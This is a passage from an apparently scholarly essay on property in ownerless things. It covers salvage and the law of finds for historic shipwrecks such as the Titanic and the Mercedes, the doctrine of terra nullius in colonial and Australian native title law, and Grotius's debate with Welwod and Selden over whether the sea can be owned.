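The ship and cargo were worth $100,000 after the fire, and the lower courts had awarded 10 per cent of that, $10,000, to the tug's side. The Supreme Court thought $10,000 was a fair reward for the whole rescue, but it halved the tug's award to $5,000 because the firemen had done part of the work. The fire department had made no claim. If it never made one, the owners of the ship and cargo would keep the other $95,000.

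A court has to judge how much weight each factor deserves. Article 13 of the 1989 International Convention on Salvage includes many of the same factors and adds the salvors' efforts to prevent environmental damage, their expenses and losses, and the readiness of their equipment. It also caps the reward at the value of the property saved. For old wrecks, the Fourth Circuit added the factor of how well the salvors protected the site's historical and archaeological value.

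The *Central America* shows how large an award can be. When the Fourth Circuit sent the case back, it predicted that the salvor, Columbus-America, would get "by far the largest share". In 1993 the trial court awarded it 90 per cent of the recovered gold, leaving the insurers to divide the rest. Columbus-America had spent years searching the deep ocean and had to invent a machine to recover the gold, far more work than the *Goliah*'s morning in a harbour.

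The appeals court also suggested awarding the salvor a percentage instead of a fixed sum. Both sides would then gain from any further gold recovered. Under a fixed award of, say, $50 million, the insurers would get nothing if the salvor raised only $40 million of gold, and the salvor would have no financial reason to raise more than $50 million.

Even with a salvage award of 90 per cent, the insurers' title had value because it entitled them to a tenth of something they had no way of recovering themselves. Under the law of finds, they would have received nothing.

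### A salvor who asked to become the owner

The *Titanic* sank in 1912 in more than 12,000 feet of water, and explorers did not find it until 1985. In 1994 a federal court in Virginia made RMS Titanic, Inc. the exclusive salvor of the wreck, which meant that the court kept everyone else away. The company promised to keep the objects it recovered together for public exhibition and not to sell them.

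In 2004, RMS Titanic, Inc. asked the court to grant it either title, under the law of finds, to the objects it had raised from the Titanic since 1993 or a salvage award of $225 million. It also wanted to keep its exclusive right to salvage what remained on the sea floor. The trial court refused to grant title under the law of finds, and Judge Niemeyer, writing for the appeals court, upheld that refusal in 2006.

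A salvor holds the property as a trustee for the owner, even if nobody has identified the owner. The company had used its position as salvor to exclude rivals for ten years. If it could now become a finder, it would own the things it had held for others, and the court could no longer supervise what it did with them. Rivals could also fairly ask why they had been kept away, since a finder has no right to stop other people from looking. They might then rush to the site and take what they could.

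Niemeyer admitted that salvage law fits a historic wreck awkwardly. It developed to encourage the rescue of people and cargo from ships in distress, and the *Titanic* could no longer be saved. But the law of finds would have given the court no control over the site. He therefore held that where no owner or insurer claims a historic wreck, the salvor can act as trustee for the public. The company could still earn a reward, possibly including ownership of some objects, with restrictions on their use.

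According to NOAA, the Virginia court granted the company title in August 2011 as a salvage award, subject to conditions and the court's continuing supervision.

An earlier expedition had recovered about 1,800 other objects from the same ship and taken them to France in 1987. A French official advertised them, received one claim, for a business card, and in 1993 gave the company's predecessor title to the rest. Niemeyer held that the Virginia court had no jurisdiction over these objects, because they had never been part of the American case.

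### The silver of the Mercedes

On 5 October 1804, a British squadron intercepted the Spanish frigate *Nuestra Señora de las Mercedes* and three other Spanish warships one day's sail from Cádiz. The *Mercedes*, which was carrying about 900,000 silver pesos from the Americas, exploded within minutes of the battle's start.

In 2007 Odyssey Marine Exploration, an American company, found the wreck at a depth of 1,100 metres, about 100 miles west of the Strait of Gibraltar. The company flew roughly 594,000 coins to Florida and claimed ownership of them under the law of finds or, failing that, a salvage award. Spain objected. So did Peru, where much of the silver had been minted, and 25 individuals, nearly all of whom claimed descent from people with cargo on the ship.

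The Eleventh Circuit ruled for Spain in *Odyssey Marine Exploration, Inc. v. The Unidentified Shipwrecked Vessel* (2011) without deciding who owned the coins. An American statute makes a foreign state's property immune from seizure by American courts, with some exceptions. The *Mercedes* was a Spanish navy ship, and none of the exceptions applied. Odyssey argued that the ship had been carrying freight for merchants, who paid 1 per cent to ship their goods, and that about three quarters of the cargo by value was private. The court replied that protecting citizens' property in dangerous waters was a naval task, and it extended the ship's immunity to everything on board.

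Odyssey returned the coins to Spain in February 2012 and received no salvage award. The court treated the ship as Spanish property, but stated in a footnote that it did not hold that the recovered cargo was also Spanish property.

This is hard on the descendants. If the merchants never abandoned their silver, the usual presumption should have helped their heirs. Instead the coins went to Spain before any court had considered the heirs' claims, and the heirs could not pursue those claims in the United States.

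### Wrecks that finders cannot have

Legislation also prevents finders from claiming many other wrecks. Under the Abandoned Shipwreck Act of 1987, enacted in 1988, the US federal government takes title to abandoned wrecks embedded in a state's submerged land, and to some others of historical importance in state waters, and transfers it to the state. The Act also excludes the laws of finds and salvage for these wrecks, so a diver who proves that one is abandoned establishes the state's ownership of it.

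The Sunken Military Craft Act of 2004 protects warships, military aircraft and their contents. The United States keeps title to its own sunken craft, however long ago they sank, unless it expressly gives that title up. Nobody can acquire a foreign military craft in American waters under the law of finds, and salvors need the foreign state's permission. The *Mercedes* lay in international waters, but a 1902 treaty requires the United States to give Spanish wrecks the same protection as its own. The Eleventh Circuit relied on both the treaty and the Act when it refused to separate the silver from the ship.

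UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural organisation, adopted its Convention on the Protection of the Underwater Cultural Heritage in 2001. The convention covers wrecks and other traces of human life that have been under water for at least 100 years. States that join must consider leaving them where they are before allowing anyone to move them, and must not allow trade in them. The laws of finds and salvage apply only if the authorities approve the work, it complies with the convention, and anything recovered gets the greatest possible protection. The convention does not decide who owns a wreck, and the United States has not joined it.

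The American statutes either make a public body the owner of a wreck that no longer has a private owner, or make sure that an existing public owner never loses title. The UNESCO convention instead restricts what people may do with a wreck, whoever owns it.

### Who pays when the court is wrong?

A court often has to choose between these rules without knowing whether a wreck has an owner. If a diver raises gold worth $1 million and the court wrongly treats it as abandoned, the owner loses all of it.

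If the court wrongly treats the gold as owned, the diver may lose nothing, because a salvor normally gets the full value when nobody claims the property. The diver loses only if the court accepts a claimant who has no right to the gold. That mistake would cost the diver $100,000 at the rate in the *Central America* case and $900,000 at the rate in *The Blackwall*, so the advantage of salvage depends on a generous award. Under sovereign immunity, the diver bears the entire risk and can end up unpaid after doing all the work.

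Evidence that somebody owns a wreck also tends to be in documents ashore, such as insurers' minute books in New York, a naval register in Spain or a treaty of 1902. A finder who stands to keep everything has little reason to look for it. The *Mercedes* was on Odyssey's own list of ships to search for, yet Odyssey told the court in its amended complaint that it had found no evidence that would confirm the ship's identity or a Spanish interest in the site. Salvage law reduces the temptation to overlook such evidence because the salvor earns a reward whether or not an owner turns up.

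The lack of a visible owner is weak evidence that a wreck has none. The evidence is stronger if nobody claims the wreck after a public notice and a fair chance to reply, especially if the owner could easily have recovered the property and chose not to.

### The San José

The Spanish galleon *San José* sank off Cartagena, in what is now Colombia, during a battle with British ships in 1708. According to Qué!'s *San José, el galeón del tesoro que aún disputan España y Colombia* (2026), it was carrying eight tonnes of gold. In October 2026 the wreck still lay at a depth of 600 metres, and Spain and Colombia still disputed who owned it.

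Lopez (2026), in *A gripping account of the hunt for the treasure-laden San José shipwreck*, reviews a book about the search for the ship and the rival claims to its cargo, which is worth a billion dollars or more. Another claimant is Sea Search Armada, an American salvage company that says its predecessor located the site in the early 1980s. In 2007 Colombia's Supreme Court held that the company was entitled to half of whatever counted as treasure rather than cultural heritage, much as Hadrian divided treasure between finder and landowner. The company began an international arbitration against Colombia in 2022.

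Spain's best argument, which succeeded in the *Mercedes* case, is that a warship still belongs to the state whose flag it flew. But that decision applied an American statute and an American treaty to coins that a company had brought to Florida, and it does not bind Colombia. Colombia has begun to recover objects from the site, and *Galeón San José* (Feliz Rodríguez, 2026) describes a documentary in which the Colombian Geological Survey presents what its scientists have learned from them.

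## Was inhabited land ever lawfully nobody's?

Everyone who claims part of the *San José*'s cargo accepts that it had owners when the ship sank. European empires often denied that inhabited land had owners. They argued that nobody had acquired it yet, so they could take it without wronging anyone.

Calling inhabited land nobody's could mean that nobody had sovereignty over it, which would make it *terra nullius*, or that nobody owned it, which would let settlers take the inhabitants' fields and hunting grounds. Colonial lawyers often confused the two.

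### From wild animals to territory

Gaius wrote that an ownerless thing goes to whoever takes it, to explain how a private person becomes an owner. Fitzmaurice's *Sovereignty, Property and Empire, 1500–2000* describes how European writers later moved this rule of first occupation from Roman private law into the law of nations, the forerunner of international law. After the Reformation, rulers wanted a basis for their authority that didn't depend on the Church, and first occupation offered one.

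Under the new version of the rule, a state could acquire sovereignty over a territory much as a hunter acquires a deer. The comparison works reasonably well for empty land. Grotius wrote that the Batavi, an ancient people whom the Dutch regarded as their ancestors, had rightfully taken an empty Holland (quoted in Benton and Straumann 2010, *Acquiring Empire by Law*). Pufendorf, however, thought that people could acquire property by occupation, but not sovereignty.

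Spain justified its conquests in the Americas as conquests. From the seventeenth century, the English, French and Dutch preferred to say that they were occupying land that belonged to nobody, a claim that Fitzmaurice calls disingenuous. They also made treaties with the inhabitants and bought land from them, sometimes while arguing that the land had no owner anyway. (A buyer who pays for land has more or less admitted that the seller owns it.)

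By the nineteenth century, European empires were often more interested in controlling other peoples' land and labour than in replacing them with settlers, so jurists concentrated on sovereignty. Many conceded that African and Asian rulers had "personal" sovereignty, meaning authority over people, but held that only modern states had sovereignty over territory. On this view, a king could rule everyone in a country whose territory was still open to the first European state that occupied it.

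### Vitoria's answer to the conquistadors

In 1539 the theologian Francisco de Vitoria lectured at Salamanca on whether Spain had any right to its American empire. He rejected the arguments that the inhabitants could not own anything because they were sinners, unbelievers or incapable of reason. Their cities, marriages, magistrates, laws and trade showed that they could reason. He concluded that they had been true owners, publicly and privately, before the Spaniards came.

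The first-taker rule applied only to things without an owner, so discovery gave Spain no title. Vitoria said that discovery supported Spain's claim no more than if the Americans had discovered the Spaniards. Benton and Straumann take the "public" ownership he attributed to the Americans to mean sovereignty, so that his argument protects both their property and their governments. His colleague Domingo de Soto said he did not know by what right Spain held its overseas empire.

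Vitoria still accepted the rule that an ownerless thing belongs to whoever takes it first, and he relied on the passage about wild animals in Justinian's *Institutes* to support it. He thought Spaniards had a right to travel and trade in the Americas. If the inhabitants let other outsiders dig for gold on common land or fish for pearls, Spaniards could do so too and keep whatever had no owner. If the inhabitants persistently used force to deny them these rights, he thought Spain could go to war. Vitoria denied that the Americas were ownerless but gave Spain other ways to justify an empire there.

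### Did people have to farm the land?

According to Fitzmaurice, Vitoria thought a society was just if it had shown it could use nature and turn things into property. He used this standard to defend Indigenous Americans. Later writers made the standard more demanding, and then argued that many Indigenous Americans failed to meet it.

Locke, whose theory bases property on labour, served as secretary to the proprietors of the colony of Carolina. He accepted that a deer belonged to the "Indian" who killed it, but he thought that people acquired land by enclosing and cultivating it. He wrote that an acre of English wheat land yielded a benefit worth £5 a year, while all the profit an Indian drew from an equally fertile acre in America might not fetch a penny in England. He thus measured the American land's value to its inhabitants by what an English buyer would pay for its products.

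Locke did not apply the same rule to common land in England. Nobody could enclose any part of that land without the other commoners' consent, because it was common by agreement and protected by law. Locke did not ask whether a Native American nation might hold its hunting grounds under a similar agreement. His argument for taking the hunting grounds therefore depends on an assumption about whose agreements count as law.

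The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel, writing in 1758, applied the argument to nations. He thought every nation had a natural duty to cultivate its land. In his view, peoples who roamed over huge areas did not truly possess them, so crowded Europeans could take the parts for which the inhabitants had no particular need. But he called the conquest of Peru and Mexico a notorious usurpation, because those were civilised empires, and he praised the English Puritans and William Penn for buying land he thought they could have taken.

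One objection to the argument from cultivation is that many of the peoples it was meant to exclude were farmers. Native Americans along the Atlantic coast grew maize, and early English colonists relied on it for food. Another is that nobody applied the rule in Europe, where an English nobleman could keep a thousand acres for deer without losing them to someone who would farm them.

### What must a state do to acquire territory?

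International courts later worked out what a state must do to occupy territory, mostly in disputes over islands and ice.

In the *Island of Palmas* case (1928), the United States claimed a small inhabited island between the Philippines and the Dutch East Indies. It based its claim on a title from Spain, whose sailors had seen the island in the sixteenth century. The arbitrator, the Swiss jurist Max Huber, held that discovery could give at most an "inchoate" title, which a state had to complete within a reasonable time by exercising authority there. The Dutch had dealt openly with the local rulers since 1677, without protest from other states. Huber ruled that this continuous and peaceful display of authority was as good as a title, and awarded the island to the Dutch.

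*Clipperton* (1931) was about an uninhabited atoll in the Pacific. A French naval officer had proclaimed sovereignty over it from a ship in 1858, and France announced the claim in a Honolulu newspaper but left no settlers and no flag. Mexico sent a gunboat in 1897. The arbitrator, King Victor Emmanuel III of Italy, ruled for France. He held that a state must normally take actual possession of a territory, but that a completely uninhabited place is at the state's disposal from the moment the state arrives.

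The Permanent Court of International Justice stated the test most clearly in *Eastern Greenland* (1933). Norway had declared in 1931 that it was occupying part of Greenland's east coast, which it said was *terra nullius*. The court ruled for Denmark, holding that a state needs both the intention to act as sovereign and some actual display of authority. Very little display was enough in thinly populated country if no other state could show more.

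These are the two elements of *occupatio*, intention and control, and as with Ghen's whale, the control needed depends on what is practicable. But the cases compared only the claims of outside states. Huber used Dutch agreements with local rulers as evidence of Dutch authority, and the islanders had no part in the arbitration. In *Eastern Greenland*, Norway argued that medieval Norse colonists had lost their sovereignty when the Inuit destroyed their settlements. The court replied that only a war between states could amount to conquest, so an Inuit victory, if there had been one, could not have ended the Norse king's title. The test works well between states such as Denmark and Norway, but it doesn't protect people whom the court doesn't regard as a state.

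### Occupants who could sell to only one buyer

The United States Supreme Court did not treat the American interior as ownerless. In 1773 and 1775, private investors bought land in what is now Illinois and Indiana from the Illinois and Piankeshaw nations. The United States later sold land there to William M'Intosh, and the investors' successors sued him for it. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), Chief Justice Marshall had to decide whether the earlier purchases gave them a title that American courts could recognise.

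Marshall held that they had not. He recognized the Native nations as the rightful occupants of the soil, with a legal claim to stay on it and use it as they chose. But in his view, a European state that discovered the land gained the ultimate title and the exclusive right to acquire the inhabitants' interest, by purchase or conquest. Britain's rights had passed to the United States, so only the United States could buy that interest.

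In Hohfeld's terms, the inhabitants had a liberty to use their land and a claim-right that settlers stay off it, but no power to sell it to whomever they liked. With only one lawful buyer, they could expect a lower price. Marshall admitted that turning the discovery of an inhabited country into a conquest was an extravagant claim. He defended it mainly by arguing that the country had been settled on this basis and that a conqueror's courts could not reject the conqueror's title. This justification is weak, but it is more candid than saying the land was empty.

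### How Australia became a "settled" colony

In 1768 the British navy secretly instructed James Cook to take possession of useful places with the consent of the inhabitants, or to claim the country if he found it uninhabited. In 1770 he claimed the east coast of Australia without the consent of its inhabitants. The first colonists arrived in 1788.

English law distinguished two kinds of colony. In a conquered or ceded colony, the existing law continued until the Crown changed it. In a settled colony, English law applied from the start because there was supposedly no law to replace. The jurist William Blackstone described settled colonies as lands that colonists had found "desert and uncultivated". Britain treated Australia as settled, although Blackstone had doubts about seizing inhabited countries.

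In 1835 the settler John Batman made an agreement with Aboriginal leaders for about 600,000 acres around what is now Melbourne. The governor, Richard Bourke, declared all such agreements void against the Crown and compared the settlers to intruders on the Crown's "vacant" lands. Marshall had also refused to recognise private purchases, but he had accepted that the sellers had a legal right to live on the land, a right Bourke's proclamation did not acknowledge.

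The Privy Council, the highest court for British colonies, confirmed this view in *Cooper v Stuart* (1889). Lord Watson described New South Wales as "practically unoccupied, without settled inhabitants or settled law" when Britain annexed it. No Aboriginal people were parties to the case, which concerned the Crown's right to take back ten acres of an 1823 land grant for a park. The landowner argued that an English property rule made that right invalid. Watson's statement was nevertheless the leading authority on Aboriginal land for the next century.

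In *Milirrpum v Nabalco* (1971), Yolngu clans challenged a bauxite mine on the Gove Peninsula in the Northern Territory. This time a court heard elders and anthropologists give evidence about Aboriginal law. Justice Blackburn found a "subtle and elaborate" system and wrote that if any system could be called "a government of laws, and not of men", it was this one.

The Yolngu still lost, because Blackburn held that English law had applied since settlement and did not recognise communal native title. He also held that the clans' relationship to the land was not property, which he thought generally included rights to use a thing, to exclude others and to transfer it. The clans let one another use their land, and by their own account could not transfer it. But being unable to transfer land seems a poor reason for denying that they had property. Nobody could sell a Roman temple either, and under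 Roman law that did not leave it open to the first taker.

The ruling led to an inquiry and then to the Aboriginal Land Rights (Northern Territory) Act 1976. LSJ's *Native title older and deeper than the Constitution* says the Act began returning land to its traditional owners.

### Western Sahara

In 1974 the United Nations General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether Western Sahara had belonged to no one when Spain began colonising it in 1884. The court answered unanimously in 1975 that the territory had not been *terra nullius*. Its people were largely nomadic, but they were socially and politically organised in tribes, under chiefs who could represent them. The court held that, whatever jurists may have thought, states of the period did not treat such land as *terra nullius*. They usually acquired it through agreements with local rulers, as Spain itself had done.

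The judges were applying the law of the 1880s, so they did not need to rely on modern values. Their account of that law may be slightly oversimplified, since Britain had acquired most of Australia without any such agreement, and they passed over some jurists who thought that only European-style states could have territorial sovereignty. But the court's main inference seems sound. If Spain needed the chiefs' agreement, it can't have believed that nobody there had the authority to give it.

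*Was the colonisation of Australia an invasion of sovereign territory?* similarly argues, "with a high degree of confidence", that Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander peoples were sovereign under the international law of the colonial period.

### Mabo

Eddie Mabo and other Meriam people, from the Murray Islands in the Torres Strait, sued Queensland in 1982 to establish that they owned their land. On 3 June 1992, six of the seven judges of Australia's High Court ruled for the Meriam people in *Mabo v Queensland (No 2)*. No Australian court had recognised native title before, according to *An unsettling decision* (Haughton, 2022).

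Justice Gerard Brennan, who wrote the leading judgment, accepted the Crown's sovereignty over the islands, which an Australian court could not question. But sovereignty gave the Crown only "radical title", a power to grant land to others or take it for itself. The Crown became the full owner on annexation only if the land had no other owner.

Earlier judges had filled this gap by treating the inhabitants as too primitive to own land. Brennan called this an "enlarged" notion of *terra nullius* because it extended a rule for empty places to inhabited ones. He rejected it as "false in fact" and discriminatory. He therefore concluded that the inhabitants' rights in land had survived the change of sovereignty and that Australian courts could enforce them.

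He could have ruled for the Meriam people more narrowly. They had gardens and recognised plots, and Europeans had long thought them more "civilised" than mainland Aboriginal people. In *The Judges Judged*, the historian Henry Reynolds (2007) explains that Brennan saw two options. The court could ask whether the islanders ranked higher on the old scale of "civilisation", or it could abandon the scale. It chose the second, so the ruling applied to the whole continent.

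The historian Geoffrey Blainey complained that the judges had applied the values of the 1990s to 1788. Reynolds concedes that this criticism was stronger than the critics' others, since Brennan openly relied on contemporary human rights law. But Brennan's factual reason does not depend on modern values. Blackburn had found from the evidence in 1971 that the Yolngu had a working system of law, even though he ruled against them.

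### What the ruling left out

Mabo helped Indigenous people least in the most heavily colonised areas. Brennan held that native title ended wherever the Crown had made a valid grant inconsistent with it, such as a grant of freehold, the ordinary form of full private ownership. He thought the court could not recognise native title at all if doing so would threaten existing titles. Three judges thought that ending native title in this way without clear statutory authority was wrongful and entitled the holders to compensation, but the other four did not.

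Claimants must also prove that they have kept up their connection with the land under their traditional laws and customs. The legal scholar Sean Brennan (2024) writes in *Commonwealth v Yunupingu* that the High Court set a high bar for this in its 2002 *Yorta Yorta* decision. The requirement is especially hard on peoples whom settlers drove off their land, because the dispossession itself broke the connection.

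The results of native title claims vary widely. In August 2026 the Western Yalanji people in Queensland won recognition of native title over 170,827 hectares (Torre, *Western Yalanji determination brings Cape York native title 'to the finish line'*, 2026). A Gunditjmara claim to part of the Victorian coast failed because the claimants did not prove a continuing connection to the area (Australasian Lawyer, *Federal Court rejects Gunditjmara native title claim over Victorian coastal area*, 2026).

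The next major case also came from the Gove Peninsula. The Gumatj clan of the Yolngu sought compensation for mining leases and other acts of the Commonwealth, Australia's federal government, between 1939 and 1969. A 1939 ordinance had declared all minerals in the Northern Territory to be the Crown's property. The clan argued that these acts had taken its property without the "just terms" that the constitution requires, and so were invalid at the time. The Native Title Act of 1993 had validated such acts retrospectively, but in return it gave holders of native title a right to compensation.

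The Commonwealth accepted that native title was property but called it "inherently defeasible", meaning that it had always been liable to end if the Crown granted the land to someone else. On this view, ending it took nothing from its holders, just as a landowner who withdraws a revocable permission takes nothing from the visitor.

The High Court rejected this argument in March 2025. The Australian Government Solicitor's *Legal briefing no. 131* (2025) sets out the three reasons that four of the judges gave in a joint judgment:

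- The argument was unnecessary, because valid laws can end any common law right, and native title needs no built-in weakness to explain why it can end.
- Native title has no such weakness under the traditional laws it comes from, so adding one would turn it into an inferior right.
- It would treat native title holders less equally than other owners, and so repeat the injustice that *Mabo* had set out to correct.

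In *Commonwealth of Australia v Yunupingu* (2025), the High Court of Australia also held that the just-terms guarantee applies to federal laws for the territories, overruling a 1969 decision. It held too that a 1903 pastoral lease had not ended the clan's non-exclusive rights over minerals.

This decided points of law but did not set a sum of money. Fellows and Mills, in *‘Just terms’, native title and the territories*, think it exposes the Commonwealth to significant liability. Compensation is also in dispute in Western Australia, where the Federal Court made a major compensation ruling in favour of the Yindjibarndi people earlier in 2026. By September, the Yindjibarndi corporation, the state and the mining company Fortescue had all appealed (McNamara 2026, *Fortescue third to appeal against Federal Court’s native title compensation ruling*).

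### Did the colonisers think in these terms?

Historians disagree about whether *terra nullius* explains what the British did in 1788 or is a later idea that writers have read back into events. Nobody now claims that officials used the phrase at the time, because it entered English only in the later nineteenth century.

Michael Connor, in *Error Nullius Revisited*, argues that no doctrine of *terra nullius* played any part in Australia's colonial history. He thinks the British of 1788 felt little need to justify themselves and that people invented legal explanations later. He also accused the *Mabo* judges of taking the idea from a 1987 book by Reynolds. Two other historians whom Reynolds discusses reach related conclusions. David Ritter thinks the colonists needed no doctrine because they took for granted that Aboriginal people had no rights in land. Bain Attwood argues that law did not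 cause the dispossession, and that the government hardly began to give a legal account of it until the 1830s.

Reynolds, defending his own work, replies that the phrase is a convenient name for an assumption that the British did make. Officials had to decide whose law would apply in the colony, and they chose English law before the first ships sailed. He also shows that the judges had other sources. Brennan cited a 1926 legal treatise, another judge cited the *Western Sahara* opinion, and an Australian jurist had used the term in 1965.

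Reynolds is much more convincing about the source of the phrase. British motives in 1788 are less certain, because the clearest statements of the doctrine he cites come from court decisions of 1847 and 1889. Other evidence suggests that British officials thought about the inhabitants' rights. Cook's instructions distinguished inhabited from uninhabited land, and in 1785 a parliamentary committee asked the botanist Joseph Banks, who had sailed with Cook, whether Britain could get land in Australia by cession or purchase. Banks thought it unlikely, since the inhabitants wanted nothing that the British could offer. This shows that officials knew they might need consent, but not that they had a theory about why they could go ahead without it.

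Benton and Straumann take a middle position on European empires in general. They find that critics of empire stated the Roman rule about ownerless things most explicitly, while colonisers used it indirectly and mixed it with other arguments. Similarly, Fitzmaurice (2014), in *Beyond “terra nullius”*, points out that writers on occupation often used the rule to deny that Europeans had a right to colonise. The middle position fits the evidence best. Both sides could use the rule, and its effect depended on whether the person applying it thought the inhabitants already held the land.

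### Which ways of holding land counted?

Few of these writers denied that people lived on the land. They concluded that it was unowned because they recognised only certain ways of holding land.

| Who decided | What the inhabitants had to show | What this left out |
|---|---|---|
| Locke | Enclosure and cultivation | Hunting grounds that a people held in common |
| Vattel | Regular use, usually by farming | Land that people used only at certain seasons |
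| Privy Council (1889) | "Settled" inhabitants and law | Aboriginal law as a whole |
| Justice Blackburn (1971) | Rights to use, exclude and transfer | Land that clans shared and could not give away |
| International Court of Justice (1975) | Social and political organisation | Probably no known people |
| High Court of Australia (1992) | Rights under their own laws and customs, maintained since colonisation | Peoples whose connection colonisation had broken |

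Every court needs some test of ownership, since otherwise anyone who had once walked across a valley could claim it, but a court can look for the inhabitants' own rules about who may use the land and enforce those. The older judges looked for English or European rules, and treated their absence as the absence of any rules. In 1919 the Privy Council wrote, in a case about Southern Rhodesia, that some tribes were "so low in the scale of social organization" that their ideas of rights could not be reconciled with those of "civilized society". Proving what their own law was would not have helped a people classed this way.

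Australian courts presumed that land had no owner even though its owners were living on it, whereas American courts presume that a sunken ship still has an owner even after a century unclaimed.

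## Does the sea belong to everyone or to no one?

European states claimed oceans as well as continents. After Spain and Portugal divided the non-European world between them in the 1494 Treaty of Tordesillas, Spain claimed the sole right to sail in the western Atlantic, the Gulf of Mexico and the Pacific. Portugal claimed the same right in the Atlantic south of Morocco and in the Indian Ocean (Ku, 1990, *The Concept of Res Communis in International Law*). Because nobody lived at sea, the main objections came from other Europeans who wanted to cross it.

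In February 1603 a Dutch captain, Jakob van Heemskerck, seized the Portuguese ship *Santa Catarina* in the Straits of Singapore. Its cargo sold in Amsterdam for more than three million guilders, almost as much as the English government's annual revenue. The Dutch East India Company had the young Hugo Grotius write a defence of the capture, and in 1609 he published one chapter of it anonymously as *Mare Liberum*. A modern edition, *The Free Sea* (2004), also includes the Scottish jurist William Welwod's attack on *Mare Liberum* and Grotius's reply, which he never published.

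On land, Grotius could follow Vitoria and argue that Portugal gained no title to the East Indies by discovering them, because they already had rulers. He needed a different argument for the ocean, which had no rulers.

### Two premises

Grotius thought that all ownership began with occupation, and he drew two premises from this:

- Nobody can own a thing that nobody can occupy.
- If nature has made a thing so that one person can use it and still leave enough for everyone else, it should stay common for ever.

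He thought that both were true of the sea, as they are of the air.

Grotius argued that the Portuguese had not taken possession of the ocean, because they had no garrisons around it and had marked off their share only with an imaginary line. If such a line were enough, he said, geometers would long ago have taken the earth from everyone else, and astronomers the sky. He also argued that sailing somewhere first gave no title to it, since every part of the sea has had a first visitor and a ship leaves no lasting trace.

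To support the second point, Grotius borrowed an old comparison with a man who lets a neighbour light a lamp from his own and has no less light afterwards. In his reply to Welwod, he added that people had divided up food because eating it uses it up, and fields because they yield little without work and the hard-working would resent sharing the crop with the idle. He argued that neither reason applied to the sea, since ships do not wear it out and it needs no ploughing.

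The first premise is weaker than it looks. By itself, it makes the sea like a wild deer, which has no owner until someone catches it, so a state with a big enough navy might still take the sea. Only the second premise gives a reason why nobody should own the sea even if somebody could.

Grotius allowed small exceptions. The Roman general Lucullus cut through a hill near Naples to let the sea into his estate, and Grotius thought a person could own an enclosed creek or fishpond of this kind if it did not get in other people's way.

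### Can anyone possess the sea?

In his 1613 book, Welwod attacked the first premise with a Roman text. The jurist Paul had written that a man can take possession of an estate by entering one part with the intention of possessing the whole, without walking over every clod. Welwod thought the same rule could apply at sea. Sailors could fix a boundary by compass and soundings, and he would have given each ruler at least 100 miles from the coast. He also argued that the sea remains the same sea although its water constantly moves, just as a legion remains the same legion after new men have replaced all its soldiers.

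In *From Private Ownership to Public Jurisdiction*, Zalewski (2023) thinks it no coincidence that Grotius left Paul's text out of *Mare Liberum*. But he adds that the text concerns land that somebody hands over, as Bartolus had noticed in the Middle Ages. A buyer who steps onto a farm gets all of it because the seller lets him, and nobody had handed the North Sea to the king of Scotland. Grotius also objected that two rulers could intend to possess the same water at the same time, and nobody could see which of them had intended it first. He asked, too, why a ruler who claimed 100 miles should not claim 150 or 200.

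The English jurist John Selden argued from what states had done. His *Mare Clausum* ("The Closed Sea") appeared in 1635 and was translated into English in 1652 as *Of the dominion or ownership of the sea two books*. Selden held that people can own the sea as well as the land, and that the sea around Great Britain had always belonged to the British crown. One of his examples was Rome's command to Pompey to clear the Mediterranean of pirates, which covered the sea as far as the Strait of Gibraltar and a strip of coast 400 furlongs deep. Since Rome had granted the sea and the coast together, Selden inferred that it was lord of both. He also read the myth in which Neptune wins the sea by lot as a distorted record of a real king who ruled it.

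Pompey's campaign against the pirates is poor evidence that Rome owned the sea. It shows that a fleet can control a sea for a time, but as Grotius pointed out, any free nation may punish pirates. Purpura, in *Liberum mare*, reports the historian Mario Fiorentini's argument that the texts on Roman fishing leases concern only lagoons, rivers and lakes. If Rome had owned the Mediterranean, it would probably have leased some of the fishing there.

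Venice is a much better example for Selden's side. According to Ku, it claimed sovereignty over the whole Adriatic and made foreign ships pay tribute, and other powers accepted this in treaties and by custom. Grotius answered that he was writing about the ocean, not a bay or a strait. That answer was sound enough in 1609, but it makes the first premise depend on how much water a navy of the time could patrol. Ku attributes the success of the open-sea principle to British and Dutch sea power as well as to Grotius's arguments. This fits slightly awkwardly with Grotius's theory that no amount of power could make the ocean anyone's property.

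Portugal may not have claimed to own the ocean. The geographer Philip Steinberg, cited in De Lucia's *Ocean Commons, Law of the Sea and Rights for the Sea* (2019), reads the Tordesillas division as creating spheres of influence, not possessions. Grotius discussed authority separately from ownership in his reply to Welwod. He accepted that a ruler could command his own subjects at sea, and his allies' subjects under a treaty, and that every nation could punish pirates. But he knew of no good argument that a ruler could have authority over a stretch of water, and so over any foreigner who sailed into it.

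### Can people use up the fish?

The second premise works well for sailing but badly for fishing. Grotius partly recognized this in 1609, when he wrote that fishing might in a sense exhaust the fish, while sailing takes nothing from the sea. Yet he also quoted the Spanish jurist Fernando Vázquez, who thought that many hunters would soon empty a forest and many fishers a river, but that fishing could not empty the sea.

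Welwod said that white fish had once come right up to the east coast of Scotland. For more than twenty years, he said, Dutch herring boats had been fishing closer and closer to the shore and breaking up the shoals, until the local crews could find nothing worth catching. So he wanted to keep foreigners out of coastal waters, although he agreed that the ocean beyond them should be free to all.

Grotius replied that the Dutch were only exercising their own right, which treaties with Scotland had confirmed as recently as 1594. The Scots, he said, could fish beside them and had the advantage of living nearer. He did not believe that the boats were scattering the fish, and said that if they were, passing ships must be scattering them too. Finally, he argued that even if fishing reduced the stock, the sea had no owner, so its fish belonged to whoever caught them.

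Welwod's evidence was thin. He had a side to defend, and he could not tell whether the Dutch had caught the fish or the shoals had moved. But in his last answer, Grotius gives up the second premise for fish and relies entirely on the first, which Venice had already made doubtful. He also applies the rule of capture to one fish at a time, whatever happens to the stock.

### What Grotius did with the Roman texts

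Welwod also objected that Roman jurists who called the sea "common to all" meant all Roman citizens. Grotius had the better argument. The jurists had a separate class for the rivers and harbours of the Roman people, which they would not have needed if "common to all" had meant "open to Romans". Grotius also cited Theophilus, a Greek commentator on Justinian's *Institutes*, who wrote "common to all men".

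The Roman texts dealt with fishermen, villa owners and builders on the beach, who were all subject to the same courts. Grotius applied them to states by treating each people as a private person among the rest of mankind. He argued that Portugal could not keep the Dutch from the Indian Ocean, just as a Roman could not keep his neighbour from the shore. Zalewski regards this as a creative and realistic use of private law to settle a question of public authority.

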